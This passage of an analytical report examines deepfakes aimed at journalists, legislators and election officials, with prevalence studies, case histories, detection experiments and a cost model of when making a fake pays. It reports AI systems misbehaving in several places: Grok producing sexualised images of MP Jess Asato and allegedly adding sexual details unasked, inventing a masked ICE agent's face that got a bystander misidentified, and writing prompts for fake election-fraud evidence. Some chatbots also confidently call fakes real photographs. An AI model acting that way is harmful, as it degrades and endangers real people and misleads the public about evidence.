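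A deepfake can also make a journalist less effective without changing anything she writes. If readers believe that Tódová took money to rig an election, they will discount her next story about corruption, however good it is. Fabricated journalism in general could lead readers to discount the whole profession. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* warns that such fabrication may make the public indifferent to wrongdoing that real reporters uncover.

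### Who the attackers are

Very little systematic evidence exists about who harasses journalists with deepfakes. Posetti and colleagues had not yet published their analysis of perpetrators when their second report came out in April 2026. Posetti and Williams link the abuse to the rise of authoritarian power, but they base this on history and prominent examples, not on survey answers about who the attackers were.

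Some attackers are individuals. Free Press Unlimited reports that a Dutch court sentenced a man to 180 hours of community service for making a sexual deepfake of the television presenter Welmoed Sijtsma. In the political cases, the people who spread a fake are usually easier to name than the person who made it. Dinko Gruhonjić, a Serbian journalist and press-freedom campaigner, received death threats after a manipulated video made him appear pleased to have something in common with a notorious war criminal. Nobody established who had made the video, but nationalist parties and activists used it to accuse him of treason, and some legitimate news outlets shared it.

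There is slightly more evidence of organisation in the Slovak case. Harabin's channel had forwarded posts from the "Gabika Ha" account 27 times before it forwarded the fake. Harabin told Kőváry Sólymos that he did not remember sharing anything like it. On the day the clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure victory for Šimečka's party. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for combating hybrid threats said the stories had similar features but that he could not prove a connection.

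When organised supporters of a ruling party attack a journalist, it is hard to say whether they are harassing someone with more power or less. An anonymous supporter holds no office and probably has a much smaller audience than the journalist, but he is acting for people with far more power than she has. Officials confiscated Ayyub's passport at the airport in 2022, for example. There is no evidence that the government was involved in the 2018 video, and its supporters could have attacked her without being asked.

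This resembles what happened to Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, whom strangers threatened after the president's lawyer accused them. But Freeman and Moss had almost no power over anyone, while a journalist who exposes a minister can get him removed from office, which gives his supporters a reason to target her in particular. Benson's student harassers wanted to get at a professor who had power over them. A party supporter who spreads a deepfake of a reporter is more often defending someone else's power, though he may believe he is standing up to an elite. The maker of the Gruhonjić video may well have had less influence in Serbia than Gruhonjić, but the parties that used it had more.

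## Deepfakes of elected officials and election workers

An anonymous deepfake of an elected official may come from a neighbour with a grudge, a rival's campaign or a foreign government, and the file seldom shows which. Local police may be able to find the neighbour, but they cannot arrest a government employee in Russia. Whether the fake is upward harassment also depends on who made it, because only the neighbour clearly has less power than the official.

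### Sexual deepfakes of legislators

The American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, published the first count of sexual deepfakes of members of the US Congress, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, in December 2024. Its researchers built a search engine to look for each member's name, nicknames and abbreviations on 11 well-known deepfake sites, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024). They found 26 members, 25 of them women. Younger members were more likely to appear, but party and home state made no difference.

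The researchers counted 35,239 mentions of these members, an average of more than 1,300 each. The project's announcement called the mentions "pieces" of deepfake sexual abuse, which is probably an overstatement, since one video can appear on several sites or several pages of one site. The researchers told every affected office, and most of the images soon disappeared, though the researchers could not explain why. They noted that a woman without the backing of Congress would be very unlikely to get such a fast response.

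For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) ran a larger search in July 2026, looking for sitting members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries on sites that host deepfake pornography, supposed celebrity leaks or covert photographs of women.

| | American Sunlight Project, 2024 | Shultz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians searched for | Members of the US Congress | 5,872 members of EU national parliaments |
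| Sites searched | 11 | 160 |
| Women found | 25, about 1 in 6 | 138, about 1 in 14 |
| Men found | 1 in 386 | 9, about 1 in 500 |
| Women's risk compared with men's | 70 times | 33 times |

Shultz's European figures count both finished deepfakes and "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to an undressing app that lets a visitor make a deepfake in a few clicks. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search results that no longer led to anything. Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names, and seven of them matched real adult performers. About the same share of women politicians turned up, so the result depends on how well Shultz excluded namesakes. Shultz classified each hit individually, which should have caught most of them.

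The rate for American women was more than twice as high, although the American researchers searched far fewer sites. Members of Congress are better known around the world than most members of parliaments such as Slovenia's. Several large deepfake sites also closed between the two searches.

Neither study identifies who made the images. If supporters of one party had made most of the American images, members of the other party should have appeared in them more often, but they did not. Supporters of both parties may have targeted each other's politicians equally, but the makers are more likely to be people who want sexual pictures of well-known women and choose politicians much as they choose actresses. Shultz found that women who were ministers or party leaders faced much higher exposure than other women in parliament, which could reflect either an interest in fame or resentment of women with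 power.

Shultz also found that countries with laws against deepfakes did no better than countries without them. This is probably partly because people increasingly make these pictures on their own devices, where neither the victim nor the police will see them unless someone posts them. Women also outnumber men in other counts. Of 50 members of the European Parliament whom researchers linked to undressing sites, 46 were women, according to Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026). Before the 2024 British general election, a sexual website carried altered pictures of more than 30 women candidates, including Angela Rayner and Priti Patel, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

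### Cara Hunter and Jess Asato

Cara Hunter was defending her seat in the Northern Ireland Assembly in April 2022 when a fake pornographic video of her spread on WhatsApp, about three weeks before the vote. A stranger messaged her to ask whether she was the woman in it. Because WhatsApp messages are private, Hunter had no public post to report and could not count the viewers. Nobody has established who made the video.

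Hunter kept her seat by 14 votes. With a margin that small, the video could easily have cost her the seat, but the result doesn't show how many votes it lost her, if any. The timing suggests that the maker wanted to damage her campaign. But someone may also have made the video for fun, and others may have passed it on because her face was on posters all over the constituency.

The motive is clearer in the case of Jess Asato, a British Labour MP who had campaigned for 18 months against undressing apps. On 6 January 2026 she condemned people using Grok, the chatbot built into X, to strip women in photographs. Around 11 January, users began asking Grok for similar pictures of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Some showed her in a bikini, and others with a swastika or pregnant with quintuplets in a kitchen. A video made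 from one of her television interviews showed men surrounding her, chloroforming her and lifting her skirt.

Asato told Oak (2026), in *Lowestoft MP says AI-generated images left her feeling "powerless"*, that her worst fear was that somebody would see the bikini picture and think it was real. Because the picture was degrading, it could also harm her if people knew it was fake. She thought the people responsible wanted to silence women, but so far she has sued, given interviews and continued to campaign.

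X repeatedly rejected complaints about the images and removed them only after a lawyer got in touch, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Asato is suing xAI, the company that makes Grok, not the users who typed the requests. Her lawyers allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details nobody had asked for, including lifting her clothes in the video. If they are right, the users are not solely responsible for what the video shows. By late October 2026, no court had ruled on this or granted the order she wants, which would make xAI delete the images and prevent Grok from producing more.

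### Politicians made to say things

Some deepfakes make politicians appear to say things they never said. In November 2023 an AI-generated recording made the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, seem to belittle Britain's remembrance of its war dead in favour of a pro-Palestinian march that weekend. Far-right accounts spread it, and Khan later said it had nearly caused serious disorder. The police decided it was not a crime.

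George Freeman, a Conservative MP, reported a fake to the police in 2025 with the same result. The video showed him announcing that he had joined a rival party, Reform UK. He immediately denied it, and people asked whether the denial was fake too, he wrote in *I was the victim of an AI deepfake*. Meta told him that the video did not break its rules.

Full Fact's *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake* traced the footage to a video about coronavirus that Freeman had posted in April 2020, before Reform UK had that name. The maker had altered his lip movements and added new speech.

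A rival's campaign can cause harm by sharing a fake it did not make. The doctored clip that drove Cheryl Bennett, the West Midlands teacher, into hiding showed her canvassing for Labour in 2024. Akhmed Yakoob, an independent candidate for West Midlands mayor, shared it and later paid damages, as Martin reported for PoliticsHome. Bennett held no public office. Her case was easier to pursue than most because the person who spread the clip was a candidate who could be identified and located.

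There are few documented fakes of local officials, judges and police officers. One of the Carmel pupils' videos imitated a member of the sheriff's office, but it drew much less attention than the videos of the principal. Local officials also make fakes themselves. Daniel Wong, the head of Fort Bend County's government in Texas, posted a campaign video in October 2026 in which AI-generated Black "supporters" praised him for helping them with work and groceries, according to Raw Story's *Texas official under fire after deepfaked voter video surfaces* (2026). Wong faced a backlash for inventing constituents.

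The scarcity of known local cases may mean that few people bother to make deepfakes of officials such as county judges. It could also mean that these cases go unnoticed, because few towns have a reporter who would write about them.

### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in Minneapolis. Within hours X users were asking Grok to "unmask" him, and pictures of a bare-faced man spread widely, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). Lead Stories (2026) reported that one account posted such a picture with a caption asking whether anyone had seen him.

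Grok had made the pictures from screenshots of a video in which a mask hid the agent's nose, mouth and jaw, so it could only invent features that plausibly matched the eyes. Thousands of different faces would have fitted equally well. A sharper picture would not have shown what was under the mask.

Posts then gave the invented face a real name, Steve Grove. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that a similar-looking man of that name owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He was not the agent. The publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune is also called Steve Grove, and the newspaper had to deny that he was the masked man.

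Some of the confusion arose without AI. People shared a picture as a portrait of Good, but it showed another woman and came from a university English department's 2020 Facebook post (Briceño, 2026, *This isn't a photo of Renee Nicole Good*). Other posts misrepresented a picture to claim that the agent had a Nazi tattoo (Goldin, 2026, *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*).

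This is a hard case because the people who wanted to see the agent's face had a good reason. Citizens should be able to find out which government agent killed someone, and his mask made that harder. While nobody knew his name, he himself fitted the description of a low-accountability actor. The people asking had far less power than he did, and many of them probably wanted an investigation. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Watch out for AI fakes and misinformation* (2026) acknowledged that people with good intentions might be sharing the false material without realising it was false.

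The pictures still could not be used to hold the agent to account, because they showed somebody else. They gave thousands of angry people a face to look for, which endangered any man who resembled it. Reporters used real evidence to identify the agent within about a day, by matching officials' remarks about an earlier incident in his career with court records. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, said that Good had tried to run over the agents. The research group Bellingcat and the New York Times contradicted this account by analysing genuine videos, according to Gizmodo.

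Requests to unmask the agent may pass all four tests for the upward use of a deepfake, since they were about him and what he had done in his job. But the harassment of the gun shop owner was not upward, because he had no authority over anyone involved. A genuine photograph of the agent's face might also have exposed him to threats, but it could at least have helped an investigation.

### Why an obscure election official is an easy target

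Khan and George Freeman had press offices and could get a denial into the national news, but most people who run American elections cannot. The country has roughly 10,000 local election offices, many with only one or two staff.

A local election official is easy to impersonate because few voters know what she sounds like. People have heard the president speak for hundreds of hours and may notice a slightly flawed imitation, but a poor imitation of a county clerk they have never heard can fool them. Recordings of public meetings contain enough speech to clone the clerk's voice.

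It also takes longer to clear the name of an official who is little known. *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*, by CivAI and two partner organisations, gives the example of a fake post, designed to look like it came from a Virginia news outlet, that says voters must pay for parking at the polls. Voters in a small town would struggle to check this because the local news might not cover such a minor matter even if it were true. A careful reader will doubt a national figure's apparent confession to a crime if no newspaper reports it, but a lack of coverage gives them little reason to doubt a county clerk's.

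Fact-checkers tend to choose the claims that spread most widely. If 3,000 of a county's 20,000 voters watch a clip, it has reached 15% of the electorate, but its audience is too small to attract national attention. The county clerk can issue a statement, but it will come from the office accused in the clip. She may also have to respond during the count, when she has the least time and rumours do the most damage.

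American officials also have less federal help than they did in 2024. The FBI has closed its task force on foreign deception, and CISA, the agency that advises on election security, has lost about a third of its workforce, according to *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and the states was weakening. The cuts matter most when the attacker is a foreign state, because counties have no intelligence services.

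### Arizona's rehearsal

Arizona had rehearsed for this kind of attack on 15 and 16 December 2023. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes organised the exercise with the Brennan Center and two other groups. Officials came from 14 of the state's 15 counties, along with police officers, emergency managers, federal agencies and companies that supply election offices. Most participants were in ten teams of eight to ten people, each named after an imaginary county.

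Each team's budget was too small to buy every protection on offer. If a team paid for training against phishing emails, for example, the organisers removed the phishing attack from its game. Another attack used a cloned voice of a state official to tell county offices to keep the polls open because of a court order that did not exist. Others used AI-generated photographs that seemed to show an election official taking part in a crime, and deepfake videos made from material on Fontes's X account. The organisers used tools that were free or cheap and needed no special skill.

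Most participants did not learn which material was fake until the end of the second day, but many had already become suspicious. They asked callers for credentials and checked instructions in group chats they had set up with the secretary of state's office and the police.

This is encouraging about the fake order to keep the polls open, because the officials who received it had another way to reach the supposed speaker, and one message to the group chat would expose it. It is much less encouraging about the photographs, which were meant for voters, who are not in the group chat. The participants also knew the exercise was about AI, which would make anyone more suspicious than on a normal workday.

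### Bucks County

In late October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election, a video on X seemed to show a man in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening postal ballots and tearing up the ones marked for Trump. The county's election board said the same day that the envelopes and ballots were not its own. The next day the FBI, CISA and the office of the director of national intelligence announced that Russians had made the video.

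The Bucks County video was staged, so it was a cheapfake and not a deepfake. It named nobody but implicated everyone who handled ballots in the county. It was one of several fakes that researchers attributed to an operation they call Storm-1516, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The operation stages scenes with actors and then has influencers with large audiences spread them.

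A foreign state gains a lot by posing as a local citizen with a phone. Americans would discount an accusation from the Russian government, but they might believe a secret recording by a horrified colleague. Angry residents of Bucks County could have threatened local staff, much as strangers had threatened Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, over something a foreign power had staged. The threats would have come from ordinary people against government staff, but the fake came from an organisation with far more money and protection than a county election office.

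Bucks County was lucky that the forgers had to imitate ballot materials the county prints, because the board could compare those in the video with real ones. The federal government also confirmed within a day that the video was fake. A cloned recording of a named clerk's voice would give officials no physical materials to compare.

### The 2026 midterms

Storm-1516 returned before the elections of 3 November 2026 with videos that misused real people's names. On 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account with few followers posted two videos against James Talarico, a former teacher and the Democratic candidate for the Senate. One appeared to show a former pupil accusing him of sexual assault. The real former pupil called the videos fake and denied the allegations, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

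A network of 15 automated accounts shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared it too. One of the videos reached roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to NPR. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

Another video, styled as a news broadcast, targeted Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It included pictures of Haya Akbik, who had interned for Brown several years earlier, and attributed invented claims to her. She told the Associated Press that the claims were "completely made up" and harmed both her and Brown, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The Pikesville recording harmed Kathryn Albert in a similar way. Copies of the videos were still online a week after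 the first post.

Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who tracks foreign propaganda, attributed the videos to Storm-1516 partly because the accounts that shared them had shared its earlier work. The videos also matched the operation's style, which typically involves filming an actor and using AI to swap in another face. Several other research groups reached the same conclusion about the Talarico videos. This is good evidence of which network was involved, but it doesn't show who in Russia gave the order. Russia has denied interfering in past American elections. CISA, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier campaigns, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the new ones.

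These fakes imitated not only real people but also the accusations that people with little power make against those with more. The supposed former pupil is the sort of person who might have a terrible story to tell about a teacher. In the same campaign, deepfakes used celebrities' faces to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

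Javaid reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that Talarico won his race and that AI advertisements, including some made by political parties, did not sway voters.

Researchers had expected fake videos to turn to voting and ballot handling around election day. Some were about voting, but the known examples do not show named election workers. In September, an AI-generated video showed masked police officers walking around a polling station and watching people vote, according to Lead Stories. Another video, a cheapfake made by relabelling, was offered as proof of new voter registration fraud in Pennsylvania. Two days after the election, Lead Stories reported that it showed a 2024 press conference about a case that had already ended.

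### Deepfakes and ordinary threats

There seems to be no documented case of an ordinary citizen making a deepfake of a named election worker. The closest cases are a rehearsal in Arizona and a staged Russian video of an unnamed man. Local cases may well have escaped notice, for the same reasons that it takes a long time to clear a county clerk's name, but a fake that led to serious threats would probably have made the news.

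Ordinary threats against election officials are common. In the Brennan Center's 2024 survey of more than 900 local election officials, 38% reported experiencing threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, up from 30% the year before. The question covers everything from rude emails to death threats, and officials with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Even if the true figure were half as high, well over a thousand officials across the country would have been affected.

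Limits in the technology probably don't explain the lack of cases. The tools that Arizona's organisers used in 2023 were already free or cheap, and they have improved since. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and again in October. The chatbots consistently disputed conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

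A better explanation is that most people who are angry with an election worker don't need a deepfake to harass her. They already believe she cheated, and they have her office's phone number. A deepfake would take longer to make than a threatening voicemail, and would be useful mainly for convincing other people.

AI may still contribute to the threats indirectly. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said in August 2026 that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of election misinformation, and that part of this is related to AI (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). A fake video of ballots or a polling station can make people angry with election staff in general, and they may then threaten whoever answers the phone. Researchers could measure this by asking officials who have received threats what the callers said they had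 seen.

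## What has become cheaper and whether people believe it

Someone who wants to harm a principal or a county clerk with a deepfake has to find source material, make the fake, reach an audience, get that audience to believe it, and avoid being identified. AI has made the first two steps much easier and has changed the other three less. The worry that deepfakes give power to anonymous, unaccountable people starts from the premise that almost anyone can now make a convincing one, which doesn't separate these steps.

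### Making the fake

The best-documented price for a deepfake comes from New Hampshire. In January 2024, shortly before the state's presidential primary, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in it. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls, and Paul Carpenter, a magician, received $150 for making the audio. He used ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024). The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

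Engineers could make one person's recorded voice sound like another's about 65 years before generative AI. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) dates the breakthrough in voice cloning to 2023, when cheap commercial services let anyone clone a voice from a short sample.

Companies can build their tools to refuse requests, so price is not the only obstacle. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus and two other image tools with a list of 40 prompts. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, according to its report *Fake Image Factories*.

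The Brennan Center's 2026 tests suggest that chatbots' refusals are still a weak barrier. The researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most declined, but Grok wrote them, Larry Norden told Hendrix. Norden guessed that Grok complied because its published instructions did not list election disinformation among forbidden activities. The researchers then gave the prompts to image, video and audio generators, and every one produced convincing fakes, Ahmed reports. The fakes included a picture of a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, a picture of a police-style raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

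Some tools also added things nobody had asked for, such as government seals and the likenesses of real officials. A user who wanted only a generic scene of fraud could therefore get a deepfake of a particular person.

In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures.

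These tests did not cover fakes of a named teacher or clerk. Refusals probably protect such people even less, because a company can block a president's name and recognise their face but has no list of every deputy head in the country. Famous people have been losing their protection too. Video tools used to bar depictions of public figures, but by late 2025 platforms were making such depictions normal, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025).

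### Source material, an audience and anonymity

Source material has become very easy to get when the target speaks in public. Barrington and her co-authors cloned 220 people's voices from each person's answers to two prompts, in a study where the average clip lasted about five seconds. The voice of a temporary ballot counter who has never spoken at a recorded meeting is harder to clone, but a photograph of her is enough for other kinds of fake.

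Reaching an audience has become cheaper only in some cases. Posting was free long before generative AI, and the fakes that did wide damage still needed others to spread them. The Biden call needed a phone company, Lingo Telecom, to carry it to voters, a service that voice-cloning subscriptions don't include.

AI can help people get fake stories past editors. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them, according to Ahmed. Without AI, a government could have hired writers to do this, but someone with a grudge against a county clerk could not. A story in a small local outlet is the kind of confirmation a doubtful voter would look for.

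*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that political misinformation is not an AI problem. This seems mostly right for national politics, because people who wanted a false story about a presidential candidate could already find one easily. It is less convincing when the target is a maths teacher. Before AI, there was no steady supply of fake evidence about her, and the few people who disliked her enough to make some usually lacked the skill.

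Deepfakes have made staying anonymous easier in some ways and harder in others. People could already post from free throwaway accounts. A genuine secret recording narrows the suspects to people who could have been in the room, but anyone with a sample of the voice could have made a clone. However, a customer of a commercial service leaves an account behind, and Dazhon Darien's became part of the evidence in the Pikesville case.

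### Whether people believe political deepfakes

In a survey of eight countries, 84% of people said they were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content, according to *Don't Panic Yet*. Evidence about the effects of deepfakes is limited. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched for experiments on how deepfakes change people's beliefs, memories or behaviour, and kept 22 of the 2,004 papers they started with.

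*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on whether people believe deepfakes. In autumn 2020, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a performance by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing extra.

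The deepfake video deceived 42% of viewers, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people like Warren less, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the audio, the text or the attack advertisement.

This is good evidence that video has no special power to deceive, but weaker evidence about upward harassment. The text version was a news headline, which already has some of a newspaper's credibility. A pupil who types "our principal is a racist" has no newspaper behind the claim, and the experiment did not compare a bare accusation like that with a recording. Warren was also famous, so most respondents must have had an opinion of her already, whereas strangers who heard the Pikesville recording had no prior opinion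 of Eric Eiswert.

In a second experiment, the same respondents watched eight news videos and tried to identify the deepfakes. 21% identified a short clip in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. People were less likely to believe a deepfake when the invented event was more scandalous. That fits the Carmel videos, which were much harder to believe than the Pikesville recording.

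People also rejected genuine videos that embarrassed their own side. In one real video, Barack Obama hinted to the Russian president at a deal after the election, and 50% of Republicans but 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic. The liar's dividend may therefore be largest among an official's own supporters, who often have the most influence over whether the official keeps the job.

Knowing a lot about politics did not help people in the first experiment, where, like someone scrolling through a feed, they had not been asked to look for fakes. It did help in the second, where politically knowledgeable people did best but still got only about 60% of the videos right.

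### How well people tell real from fake

Barrington and her co-authors ran two listening tests with 604 people. In the first, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were AI-generated. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the typical listener always answered correctly. When one clip was an AI clone of the voice in the other, the typical listener said "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 11% when the clips were of two different people with similar voices.

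This seems to be the source of the 80% figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It measures how closely a clone resembles the original voice, not whether listeners think the clone is human. In the second test, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would have scored 50%.

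A school board that relied on one member's judgement of whether a leaked recording was real would do only slightly better than chance. Listeners call real recordings real 67.4% of the time and clones real 39.2% of the time. If a recording is equally likely to be real or cloned, a listener who thinks it is real will be right about 63% of the time (67.4 ÷ 106.6).

Listeners did better on longer clips, so they might do better on a 40-second recording like the Biden call than on clips of about five seconds. But the listeners knew some of the voices were artificial, and the first people to hear a leaked recording usually have no such warning.

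Groups can detect fake speech much better than individuals can. In an earlier experiment, *Warning*, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the speech clips they heard, and playing them examples of deepfakes first barely helped. When everybody's answers for each clip were averaged, a fake scored as more suspicious than a genuine clip about 95% of the time, against 74% for individuals. Averaging works when people judge separately, because they then make different mistakes. The people commenting under a viral post have read each other's comments first, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. The experiment also used older synthetic voices, which were probably easier to detect than today's.

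*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants, and found that people detected high-quality deepfakes about as well as chance. *Is this real?*, a paper from January 2026, summarises studies in which people identified deepfake faces no better than chance or, at best, about 60–65% of the time, but accuracy for videos ranged from 58% to 89%. Training does not improve accuracy much. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on faces reached only 62.2% even in experiments designed to improve it.

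*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found that people are better at detecting deepfakes of someone they know. A teacher's colleagues may therefore spot a fake of her that strangers cannot. This helps her somewhat at school but hardly at all on TikTok, where most viewers are strangers.

Nearly all these experiments used deepfakes that predate the current tools. Barari and his co-authors made theirs by 2020, and the searches for the meta-analysis ended in October 2024. Accuracy on faces cannot fall much further, since it is already close to chance. Accuracy on video had more room to fall, so the figures of 80% and more are probably out of date.

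### Whether warnings undo the effect

A warning that something is a deepfake can fail because people don't believe the warning, or because the damage remains even when they do.

Barari and his co-authors found that giving people information about deepfakes and prompting them to think about accuracy each reduced the effects only sometimes, and only somewhat. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from 10 countries. They found that deepfakes heightened people's emotions, and that how credible people found a deepfake and how willing they were to share it varied with their media literacy. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, told Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, that viewers who see a public figure do something bad in a video might still feel negatively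 about that person after recognising the video as synthetic. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but the experiments give no reason to think that labelling a video as synthetic removes the feeling.

A label identifying a video as AI-generated also doesn't tell viewers whether the person shown said those words. In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released an advertisement in which an AI-generated James Talarico delivered remarks that the real Talarico had made, but some were reworded or taken out of context. Viewers who knew that the figure was artificial still had to work out which words were his.

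Since 2 August 2026 the California AI Transparency Act has required companies to put data about origin in every image their AI tools generate, and to give the public free tools for detecting synthetic media. The law applies to providers with a significant user base in the state, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), and the threshold is a million users. That month reporters tested thirteen companies' detection tools and judged, in the full headline of Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, that they needed work.

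Many people will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. When the Brennan Center's researchers did so with their own fakes, some of the chatbots that failed the test described the pictures as photographs of real events and credited them to real people. The researchers found little improvement when they repeated the test after the California law took effect, because most chatbots do not look for the labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Gemini, the exception, read the hidden data and told the user what it found, without claiming to have settled whether the picture was real.

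The law doesn't require one company's label to be readable by another company's tool, Norden told Hendrix. A parent who receives a fake picture of a teacher and asks a chatbot that can't read its label may therefore get a confident answer that the picture is genuine. That is worse than no answer, because it seems to be a second source confirming the picture.

### When a fake is worth making

A simple model shows how these costs combine. Let b be what harming the target is worth to a person, c the cost of making and posting the fake, q the chance that somebody identifies them, and s the cost of the punishment that would follow. The person makes the fake if

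b > c + q × s

Anyone whose grudge is worth more to them than the right-hand side goes ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a convincing fake used to cost $500, mostly to pay someone with the skill, and now costs $10, and that the punishment is equivalent to losing $2,000.

| Chance of identification (q) | Expected punishment (q × s) | Threshold when c is $500 | Threshold when c is $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
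| 0.05 | $100 | $600 | $110 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,010 |

Cheap tools lower the threshold by $490 in both rows, so any difference in their effect comes from how many people have grudges of each size. Suppose 1,000 people are annoyed with a principal. Harming her is worth more than $110 to 300 of them, more than $600 to 40, more than $1,010 to 12 and more than $1,500 to 5. Cheap tools then add 260 potential makers where q is 0.05 and 7 where it is 0.5. Mild resentment is surely much more common than hatred, so cheap tools matter most where attribution is weak.

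With c at $10, raising q from 0.05 to about 0.3 would return the threshold to $600. In this example, identifying about three makers in ten would cancel the effect of the lower price.

The model also has to account for belief, because a framing fake is worth b only if people believe it. If 40% of the audience does, roughly the rate in the Warren experiment, and the value shrinks in proportion, b has to exceed $275 instead of $110. A degrading fake doesn't need this adjustment, which may be one reason why so many of the fakes that pupils make are sexual or mocking.

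The model includes only the maker's expenses, and the target's losses are usually far larger. Kushner paid $11 to sign up with ElevenLabs and, after a few minutes, could type any phrase and hear it in a copy of his own voice. The results were middling but improved with effort. Because of a similar recording, Eiswert spent months on leave, needed a police guard and lost his post at Pikesville, and detectives spent more than three months on the case. The Carmel hoax was solved quickly, but a captain in the sheriff's office still said that such cases take "a lot of time and manpower". The maker faces no such losses unless a court or a school imposes them.

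People also act on their own guesses about the chance of being identified and the penalty, so harsher penalties will not deter someone who has never heard of them. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million over the Biden call. If he had foreseen that fine, even a 1% chance of being identified would have meant an average loss of $60,000, so he probably expected something much milder or did not think about it. Darien's lawyer said much the same of his client.

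The model does not account for impulse. A pupil who has just had a detention does not estimate q. Speed may matter more than price here, since someone can make a fake in five minutes and post it while still angry, whereas a week of editing left time to reconsider.

The model also treats the maker as acting alone. Pupils often make fakes for each other, and their friends' approval adds to b even when nobody much dislikes the teacher. At Thomas Michael's school, pupils kept asking the account's owner for more videos, at almost no risk to themselves.

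## Who gets identified and punished

In the documented cases, people who make deepfakes to attack journalists and politicians are more often anonymous, and more often unpunished, than people who make them to attack teachers. People who worry about cheap deepfakes tend to assume that the makers are both anonymous and unpunished, but a maker whose name is known may still go unpunished.

### Anonymous to whom

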